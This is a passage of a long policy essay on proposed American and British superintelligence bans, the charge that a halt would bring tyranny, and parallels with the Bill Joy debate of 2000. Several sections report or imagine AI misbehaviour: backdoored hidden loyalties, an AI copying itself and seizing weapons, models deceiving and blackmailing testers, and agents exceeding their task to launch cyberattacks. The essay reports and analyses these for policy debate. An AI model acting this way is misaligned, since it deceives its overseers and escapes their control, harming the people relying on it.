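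Haskins argues that officials who decide which advanced models may exist could limit lawful activity, favor politically connected companies or advance an ideology. AI increasingly affects how people get information and educate their children, so control over it would give the government great influence over their lives. He also cites the financial losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, as reasons to doubt the federal government's competence. He admits these losses prove little, and he is right, since a regulator doesn't have to make a profit.

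His main worry is well founded. The bill would put these powers in a Cabinet department, whose head the president can fire at any time, and the department's scientific board would only advise. Sanders and Casar would hand the department to a president they oppose, in a year when the government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". He might therefore spare friendly companies and enforce the ban against the others.

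Congress could reduce this danger and still keep the ban. A five-member commission regulates nuclear reactors, for instance, and no party may hold more than three of its seats. In the replies, Casar mostly explains why the government should act at all, which Haskins hardly disputes, and says little about how to stop a president from abusing the department.

Haskins prefers to leave more regulation to the states, because a captured state regulator does less damage than a captured federal one. That approach is sensible for regulating chatbots for children, but it would work poorly for banning superintelligence, since a company could move to the most permissive state and the danger to everyone else would be the same. He acknowledges that fifty sets of rules would be hard to comply with.

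### Policy toward other countries

Schlangen and Haskins object to the American government's power over people and companies in the United States, and their objections would apply regardless of what other countries did. The charge that a halt needs a world government or military force has little to do with this bill, which creates no international authority and binds no foreign state.

The proposal sets the very broad goal of preventing the development of superintelligence "anywhere in the world". To pursue it, the United States would seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use policies such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", and negotiators would face the questions about force and inspection when they decided what "enforceable" meant.

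Trump repeated in the same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. That misdescribes the bill. Sanders compared the treaty he wants to the one Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases while both countries remained fully sovereign. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019, so the example does more to address the fear of world government than the fear that a halt won't last.

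Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, raised a more practical objection. He doubted that China would limit itself if the United States did. Casar argued that a pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. That would probably be true for a while, but once Chinese models caught up, their developers might well make advances of their own.

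### The British bill and a narrower American one

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, introduced a bill of his own in September 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, treats Sobel's bill and the American proposal as parts of the same campaign to ban superintelligence. A ban would matter in Britain mainly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

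British law protects citizens less than American law does against a badly drafted ban. An American court can strike down a vague criminal statute, as in *Johnson*, but a British court cannot overturn an Act of Parliament. The British court can interpret the act narrowly or declare that it conflicts with human rights, and Parliament can then leave the act unchanged. In practice, a bill from a member who is not a minister seldom passes unless the government gives it time for debate.

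Neither country had enacted a ban by early December 2026. The Senate and House versions of the Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee in early November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first, and its Republican majority makes that very unlikely. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona soon called for the same pause, regulation and permanent ban. But Trump could veto any bill, and the Democrats would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

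Casar has since suggested starting with a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone. In November he posted "Ban RSI" and said in a podcast interview that such a "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced a plan to include a temporary ban on RSI in a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

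A narrower bill could omit the new department and the ban on possessing a model that can deceive people. It would mainly affect the few companies that can afford to have AI develop frontier AI. Congress would still have to write the definition that the larger bill lacks. If the law forbade only AI that improved itself without human input, a company could comply by having an engineer approve each step without really understanding it. If it also forbade AI that greatly accelerated research, it could cover the coding tools that nearly every AI laboratory uses. In either case, inspectors would need to see how a company's researchers work, which is more intrusive than counting its chips.

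## Is uncontrolled AI the greater threat to freedom?

Uncontrolled AI may well be the greater threat to freedom, but nobody has shown that it is. The answer depends on how likely tyranny would be if AI development continued, and few people have tried to estimate that. Critics of a halt tend to compare it with a world that stays about as free as it is now. Advocates reply that the race to build powerful AI could end that freedom too, because a small group might use AI to take over a state, a government might use it to watch everyone, or an AI might escape human control.

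### Coups that need fewer people

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many other people to go along with it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that AI able to do most of the work of soldiers, officials and weapons designers could let a few people seize power without needing many others to cooperate. A head of state could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If the company then used that model to build its successors, they might inherit the hidden loyalty, and so might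 military systems based on them. Or a few people with sole use of the most capable models could have them plan a coup, hack into the army's computers and design new weapons before anyone else had comparable AI.

These plots work best with AI that does exactly what its owner wants, so progress in making AI obedient could make a coup easier while reducing the danger of losing control of it.

A halt that began early enough would keep would-be dictators dependent on other people. But the remedies Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose do not require a halt. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems.

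A halt with exceptions could even add to the danger. If governments let one approved group continue, as Dean Ball expects they would, only that group would have advanced AI, which is the situation the Forethought report warns about. MIRI's draft treaty would hold armies and governments to the same limits as everyone else, which is safer in this respect. Still, a country that cheated successfully would face no rival with comparable AI.

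### Surveillance for less than a dollar a year

In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and perhaps 170,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people. But they could follow only a fraction of the population closely, because a person had to listen to each recording and read each report.

AI could do most of that work. People speak about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 21,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model. At 10 cents per million tokens, about what some developers charge for their cheapest models, a government could have a model read everything a person said in a year for about 80 cents. Bostrom's estimate for his wearable tag was about 175 times as high. Recording and transcribing speech would add to the 80 cents, but emails and text messages need no transcription.

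Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a government might use powerful AI to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly, and to stamp out disloyal groups before they grew. He thinks the need for human staff limits today's autocracies, since people often refuse to be as cruel as their rulers want. He also thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution, and that AI would make the recordings useful. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

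A halt to frontier training would do little to prevent mass surveillance with AI. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was probably already good enough to detect forbidden opinions, and that the hard part was collecting the conversations. More capable AI would help a government collect them by breaking into phones and computers, so a halt would remove some of the danger. But even MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models in use. A law against mass surveillance would address the problem more directly.

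### An AI that voters could not remove

An AI beyond human control could end self-government even without a human dictator. Developers train a model by rewarding good results rather than programming its goals directly, so it may end up pursuing something slightly different from what they intended. Testers could miss this if the model behaved differently once people were using it. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down, so a sufficiently capable AI might copy itself to other computers, acquire money and take control of weapons. If people survived, they would be ruled by an AI that they could not vote out and that would not die of old age.

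People might also hand over control voluntarily. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, suggests that the economic and military advantages of giving control to more intelligent systems may be hard to resist. A government could presumably take control back at first, but it would risk falling behind others that left the systems in control.

Amodei does not think AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks people who say so have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He still considers the danger real, because models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He can imagine a model that has read many stories about AI rebellions and comes to expect that it will rebel too, or one that concludes it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else.

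Hunt cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the worst case is a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". He adds that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, is concerned about AI that evades human oversight. Neither warning includes an estimate of how likely such a loss of control is.

These dangers can also combine. One participant in an online discussion of the Forethought report pointed out that someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power, and could hardly have people supervise it after choosing AI to avoid relying on people. If the AI proved untrustworthy, the coup would put it in power instead.

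### Does a pause concentrate power?

Pope also thought AI threatened freedom, but mainly because people could control it so well. In his contribution to the 2023 debate on pausing, he argued that AI concentrates power by default. Unlike an employer with an employee, a developer can choose everything a model sees in training, try one prompt after another without the model remembering, and restore an earlier copy if the result is disappointing. The richest organisations can also afford the most compute, so they build the best models. Pope expected governments, companies and wealthy people to be able to buy extremely loyal intelligence directly.

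*All Watched Over* makes a similar point three years later. Computers became smaller and more widely distributed from the 1970s, but AI is moving into ever larger data centers, and the essay suggests that concentration of power may be the "default path". Pope also sees one important force against concentration. Models are so much cheaper to run than to train that an owner can offer a model's skills cheaply to everyone.

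In his view, whether a pause would concentrate power further depended on who had to stop. If all the leading laboratories stopped, others could catch up and power would probably become less concentrated, but if only half stopped, the rest would pull further ahead. He thought regulation might even spread AI more evenly on average, because countries that were behind would probably regulate it less. He saw China as the exception, since it was close to the front, enthusiastic about AI and already authoritarian.

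Pope's essay is therefore a better argument against certain enforcement powers than against a pause itself. He particularly feared a panel that had to approve each new use of AI and could refuse on broad grounds, such as the effect on jobs. He thought politicians would fight to control it, and its officials would have an interest in never declaring the safety problem solved. He wanted any such panel to decide only narrow safety questions, using the most objective measures available. He also wanted to ban governments from using AI for mass censorship, and to prevent officials and the rich from having much better AI than the public for long.

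By that last standard, a universal halt would do fairly well, since it would keep the best secret models from getting much better than the public ones. A licensing system that gave the best AI to a few approved developers would do badly.

One reader doubted that developers' control would last, arguing that an AI as capable as a person might find flaws in the software around it and alter its own weights, which a human prisoner cannot do to his own brain. Pope replied that human workers are not imprisoned, so even imperfect confinement gives a developer more control over an AI than an employer has over a person. He also thought developers could choose training data that gave the AI no inclination to escape. If he was right, the danger comes more from whoever owns the AI than from the AI itself.

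### Amodei and the autocracies

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, autocracies would keep going. He saw no way to convince them to stop.

He worried most about China, which is second to the United States in AI and already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He was not sure that even nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large enough lead, because AI might help it find submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. A 2026 Anthropic policy paper also argued that democracies must lead in AI.

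This objection is strong against a halt by democracies alone but weaker against a treaty that includes China, partly because Amodei himself describes a way to enforce one. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, thinks export controls on them mostly work, and wants to use the controls to hold autocracies back for a few years. If he is right, the United States and its allies could use the same controls to support a treaty for a few years, provided they stopped too. After that, China might make enough advanced chips of its own. One reader of the essay noted that Amodei rejects what he calls "doomerism" about AI's goals but is almost as pessimistic himself about the chances of slowing down.

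By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing AI development, though not about stopping it. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI more capable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

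His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would eventually try to coordinate worldwide. Training would continue throughout, and he still wanted to deny China advanced chips so that it could not overtake the United States.

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the state newspaper Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". These reactions make a treaty look less likely, but China was responding to a plan that would have kept it behind, and it might respond differently if both countries had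 to stop.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. This second question is the hardest for Amodei, because a democracy that lost control of its own AI could not protect anyone from China.

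Anthropic, which makes this argument, also has an interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow. Amodei does include his own side among the likely abusers. In January he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth.

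### When would a halt be the safer choice?

Nora Belrose gave some of the few numerical estimates in this dispute, in an exchange with David Manheim below her 2023 essay. She put the chance of tyranny at about 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked. She put the existential risk from failed alignment, meaning failure to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, at 1 to 2 percent. She concluded that tyranny would be the most important effect of an enforced pause.

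To check that conclusion, let *C*₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a halt and *C*₁ the chance with one. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the corresponding chances of lasting tyranny by people. A takeover by AI counts as a catastrophe here, so that it does not count twice. If catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad and cannot both happen, a halt is better when

*C*₀ − *C*₁ > *T*₁ − *T*₀.

In words, the halt has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of tyranny.

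The midpoints of Belrose's ranges are a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe without a halt (*C*₀) and a 35 percent chance of tyranny with one (*T*₁). If a halt removed the whole risk of catastrophe, and tyranny were impossible without a halt, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points and raise the chance of tyranny by 35, doing far more harm than good. Under the same assumptions, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent would narrowly favor the halt, but would oppose it if it removed only half the risk.

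But tyranny is also possible without a halt, and Belrose does not say in her comment how likely she thinks that is. The table keeps *T*₁ at 35 percent and shows how high that probability, *T*₀, would have to be for a halt to be the better choice.

| Chance of catastrophe without a halt | If the halt removes all of that risk | If the halt removes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | above 33.5 percent | above 34.25 percent |
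| 10 percent | above 25 percent | above 30 percent |
| 40 percent | any value | above 15 percent |

Even with Belrose's own figures, therefore, a halt would be better if coups and surveillance would otherwise give the world more than about a one in three chance of lasting tyranny. She presumably thought that chance was much lower. Her wording better fits a total risk of 30 to 40 percent under a pause, but she may have meant that a pause would add 30 to 40 percentage points to the existing risk. In that case, her conclusion would stand whatever the existing risk was.

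Her optimism about alignment also makes a low value of *T*₀ harder to defend. If developers can reliably make AI do what they want, dictators can too, as Pope's essay makes clear. Someone who expects AI to be obedient should therefore worry less about catastrophe and more about coups. This makes zero a poor guess for *T*₀, though it doesn't justify a value as high as one in three.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad. Suppose *T*₀ is 5 percent, so that with Belrose's other figures a halt raises the probability of tyranny by 30 percentage points and lowers that of catastrophe by 1.5. The halt would then be worthwhile only to someone who thought catastrophe more than 20 times as bad as tyranny. Some people think extinction is that much worse, because humanity could still recover from a tyranny. Others would consider a permanent tyranny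 worse than extinction.

A tyranny that grew out of a halt to AI development might be easier to overthrow than one with advanced AI, because it would still need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders as Soviet troops did in 1991. But a world government would have no freer neighbors, which is Caplan's worry, and it could also use today's models to watch its citizens.

The formula also assumes that the halt works. If Belrose is right that it would not work and that partial pauses backfire, campaigning for a halt could be a mistake even for someone whose estimates favor an enforced one.

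### How much does the evidence settle?

The evidence about AI catastrophe has changed since 2023. That year, Barnett and Pope were both encouraged that GPT-4 seemed to judge moral questions about as well as an ordinary adult. Pope added that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, had misbehaved openly and so was clearly not waiting for a better moment to misbehave. The deception that testers have since found and the attacks by OpenAI's agents are evidence that AI is harder to control than those observations suggested. But an agent that breaks into a company's computers is far less capable than one that could rule a country, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability of catastrophe from such incidents.

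Expert opinion does not narrow the range much either. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. That is several times Belrose's figure and far below 40 percent. The researchers also had no record of successfully forecasting anything comparable.

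Estimates of how likely tyranny is without a halt are even rarer. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted roughly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. But most took place in poor countries with weak institutions, and none of the plotters had AI that could replace an army.

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand. This was a personal judgement from before modern AI, and it concerned a single global regime. If dictatorship in one large country counts as tyranny, tyranny is close to certain, since such dictatorships already exist.

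Of these risks, tyranny under a halt is the only one that the halt's designers can do much about. Manheim objected that Belrose's estimate of 30 to 40 percent did not distinguish a global body with military powers from an ordinary treaty with inspectors. Belrose replied that she gave the treaty some chance but thought a working pause would very likely need global governance.

Suppose she thought there was an 80 percent chance that global governance would be necessary, and a 5 percent risk of tyranny under an ordinary treaty. For the overall risk of tyranny to be 35 percent, the risk under global governance would have to be about 42 percent. If an ordinary treaty were enough, it would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points to be justified, even if there were no risk of tyranny without it. Someone who accepted Belrose's 1.5 percent estimate of catastrophe would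 still oppose that treaty, unless the chance of tyranny without it was above 3.5 percent.

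## How closely do the charges repeat the objection made in 2000?

Today's critics reason much as Bill Joy's critics did in 2000, and some are the same people, but they seldom cite the earlier exchange. Joy's critics argued that a worldwide ban could not work, that it would leave the technology to the least responsible people, and that enforcing it would destroy freedom. Opponents of a halt to frontier AI now make all three arguments. The main difference is that training frontier AI takes thousands of expensive chips, whereas Joy feared technologies that anyone with the right knowledge could use.

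### What Joy proposed

In the Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried most about self-replication, because a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that copies itself can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He thought individuals could cause a disaster with these technologies because they would not need large facilities or rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

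He doubted that defensive shields would work in time, and thought they might be as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. That left relinquishment, which he wanted to achieve "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the relinquishment of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before a treaty banned them in 1972.

Joy acknowledged that inspecting the new technologies would be more intrusive than inspecting nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that monitors can measure, and military nuclear work was reasonably separate from civilian work. Companies would develop the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to examine commercial research "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". He hoped that new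 protections for trade secrets would make inspection acceptable, and that scientists would adopt an ethical code and report violations.

The ban on biological weapons was a poor model for verification. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons program after joining it. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' confidential information. Joy had predicted much the same resistance in his essay a little over a year earlier.

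### What his critics replied

Max More, a philosopher who led a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, answered Joy within weeks. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), his essay, called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could cure them or defend them, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible countries stopped, he argued, they would disarm themselves. He wrote that coercion would turn the idea "from utopian fantasy to frightening dystopia".

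More also wrote that relinquishment would bring "authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its purpose". This is close to the charge against AI treaties today, but he made it in parentheses and left the argument for a later piece.

Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), sharing Joy's concern about the dangers but rejecting his remedy. He thought that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology would "push these technologies underground", where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He called giving up technological progress "economic suicide", a phrase that also appears in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. In 2003 he said that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that trying to relinquish them would distract from building defenses, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century*.

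The objection made in 2000 did not include the charge that relinquishment was totalitarian. Kurzweil made that charge explicitly in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, where he argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies, and that even this would probably fail because work would continue in secret.

He did accept narrower limits, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another design would make self-copying machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that whoever ran it could stop them. The proposed AI chips that shut down without a fresh license would work in much the same way and carry the same risk of abuse.

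Kurzweil also wanted regulators to oversee the field and police to use "computer-assisted surveillance". He noted that intelligence agencies already scanned many telephone calls for particular words. So Joy would have inspected laboratories to enforce a ban, while Kurzweil would have let most of the research continue and watched for people who misused it. Kurzweil's approach would interfere less with scientists but might interfere more with everyone else, since the police can't know in advance who will misuse a technology that anyone can get.

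Joy and Kurzweil may have disagreed less than it seemed. Kurzweil took Joy to want whole fields closed, but Joy wrote of technologies "that are too dangerous" and never said exactly which research had to stop. Kurzweil thought they disagreed about how narrowly to define that research.

### The same people after 2023

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter of March 2023. He said that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion, and that those who paused could fall far behind companies or countries that did not. The second reason was a milder version of his warning about economic suicide.

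A year later, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) wrote that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict development" of any fundamental AI capability, because general intelligence is such a broad idea. He also asked whether people would really want their own side to observe a ban on autonomous weapons that an enemy ignored. But he called the European Union's AI Act an encouraging sign and warned that an arms race could lead developers to neglect safety. The headline recalls his reply to Joy, but the extract mentions neither Joy nor totalitarianism. It repeats the claim that bans don't work without the claim that they lead to tyranny.

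More was blunter in an essay quoted in Cannon's *AI Apocalypse* (2023). He called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures even worse, "especially bombing data centers and jailing people for working on AI". He added that nobody should tell him this wasn't implied. That was a fair reading of Yudkowsky, who had proposed airstrikes and written that people who defy a law go to jail, but the six-month letter suggested neither.

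According to Cannon, More also expected China and Russia to ignore a moratorium and thought AI might leap ahead when it ended. He wanted companies to keep some AI research confidential so that bad actors could not catch up too quickly. That is hard to reconcile with his 2000 essay, in which he compared limits on knowledge to burning books. A company keeping its own secrets is far less threatening than a state banning ideas, but More was conceding that some knowledge is better not shared.

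In another essay that year, he complained that precautionary regulation prevents people from learning because it forbids "trial and error". The futurist David Wood, in a reply titled *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* (2023), denied that people who worry about an AI catastrophe think everyone is doomed unless all development of advanced AI stops. Wood wanted to steer AI, but his denial did not hold for Yudkowsky, who had made almost exactly that claim in TIME three months earlier.

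Yudkowsky and More debated each other online in January 2026, along with two other veterans of the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology that was active around 2000. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky again proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that did not comply. The opposing idea was a "technological immune system" of defenses, such as vaccines against engineered diseases.

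This argument was also old. In 2000 Kurzweil pointed out that antivirus software had kept the damage from computer viruses to less than a thousandth of the benefit of computer networks. Joy had already warned that an immune system built to protect the biosphere from nanotechnology might attack the biosphere instead.

Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a worldwide AI halt, was an enthusiast for superintelligence in his Extropian days. He came from the same circle as More, so he must have known the case against bans long before he proposed one.

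### Citation or resemblance?

Critics of a pause who explicitly cite the exchange with Joy are much harder to find. Kurzweil's website again carries his old reply, titled *Promise + Peril*, on a page dated January 2024. This is weak evidence of a link to the pause debate, because the essay is still about nanotechnology and genetics, and the date may only record when someone set up the page.

Barnett, Belrose and Hanson based their arguments on tax havens, arms treaties and the habits of regulators, and do not seem to have cited Joy or his critics. The closest thing to a link with the 2000 debate is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019, in which he took up Joy's fear of destructive individuals and which Barnett later quoted.

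Cannon made much the same argument as Kurzweil without citing him. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the risk from AI was momentous, but thought a moratorium "almost certainly wouldn't stop many secretive entities". Others had told him that advanced AI cost too much to develop in secret, but he doubted it because hardware was getting cheaper and algorithms were improving. He also wanted power to become more decentralized. He was discussing More's essay, so he may have known the older debate, but nothing he wrote shows that he took the argument from it.

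He could easily have thought of it himself, since any ban on something profitable and easy to hide invites the same objections, as the American ban on alcohol did in the 1920s. Some critics in 2023 objected on other grounds. Reason (2023) complained that the open letter's demand for confidence in an AI's effects required "nearly perfect foresight", which would be a problem even if enforcement were easy.

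### Can anyone build it?

In 2000 both sides thought dangerous technology would soon be within almost anyone's reach. Kurzweil expected a routine biotechnology laboratory to be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. This premise has held up poorly so far. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed. Joy thought the breakthrough needed for machines that could build almost anything from atoms was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has made such a machine yet.

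His forecast about computers was much better. He expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, and thought they would be enough for intelligent robots. A personal computer in 2000 did very roughly a billion operations a second. An H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, does about 400,000 times as many. But a single H100 would take about 7,900 years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so developers have to use tens of thousands of them together.

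Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, don't have to be mined or refined and can be copied freely. Algorithms and model weights are like Joy's ideas, but advanced chips are more like uranium. Joy didn't foresee that AI would depend on such hardware. As long as dangerous AI needs chips as well as algorithms and weights, a government can limit it by counting chips. If training costs keep falling, as Barnett expects, chips will matter less and AI will become more like the technologies Joy described.

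### Who would cheat, and could they hide?

The claim that defectors gain has barely changed since 2000, and it is probably stronger now. The profits were mostly forecasts then, whereas companies now sell AI to hundreds of millions of people. Joy noted that his contemporaries, unlike the atomic scientists, were not at war with an implacable enemy. He thought that habit, desire, the economic system and a "competitive need to know" drove them instead. National rivalry is now a motive too, because American and Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest between their countries.

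Far fewer parties could defect from an agreement on frontier AI than from the restrictions debated in 2000. Kurzweil described nanotechnology as the work of many projects with different goals, and More imagined having to persuade everyone on Earth. For the next few years, an AI agreement would mainly have to bind a few governments and the companies they regulate.

More's answer to defectors was for open societies to develop the technologies faster so they could defend themselves. Amodei made a similar case about AI and autocracies in January 2026, before he came to favor a slower pace, though the similarity seems to be the only link between the two arguments.

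The warning about underground work fits today's proposed limits on research much better than the limits on data centers. A company could hardly hide a frontier data center that draws tens of megawatts, though a determined government might. Small groups could easily hide research on better algorithms, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban much of it. That ban would limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as Joy proposed, so the objections made in 2000 apply to it almost unchanged.

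Kurzweil's test of how narrow a ban is leads to a similar result. A cap on the largest training runs is fairly narrow, because people could keep using existing AI and develop many specialised systems. A ban on more efficient methods for general-purpose AI comes much nearer to shutting down a field. Kurzweil might reject even the cap, given what he wrote in 2024 about restricting fundamental capabilities.

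A recent example of narrow relinquishment comes from biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror bacteria, urged colleagues not to make them. These organisms would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules and might evade immune systems. No police were involved. But such bacteria were probably at least a decade away and nobody expected to get rich from them, so the scientists' restraint is weak evidence of what AI companies would do.

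### What critics can now read

Joy wrote only a few paragraphs on verification and named no agency, threshold or penalty. More therefore had to imagine the enforcement he called a dystopia, and readers could not check whether he was right.

Critics of a halt can now read draft treaties and bills. They can object that the draft by Scher and colleagues has officials interview scientists and track their jobs, while defenders can reply that it lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Chilson and Schlangen based much of their criticism on particular clauses in American bills, and a legislature could remove those clauses.

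Some charges are not based on these drafts. Thiel's world government that logs every keystroke, for example, does not come from any of them, and the one-sentence statement of October 2025 gives critics even less to examine than Joy's essay did. Even a detailed draft shows only the powers officials would have at the start, so critics who say those powers would grow over several decades are still forecasting, as More was in 2000.
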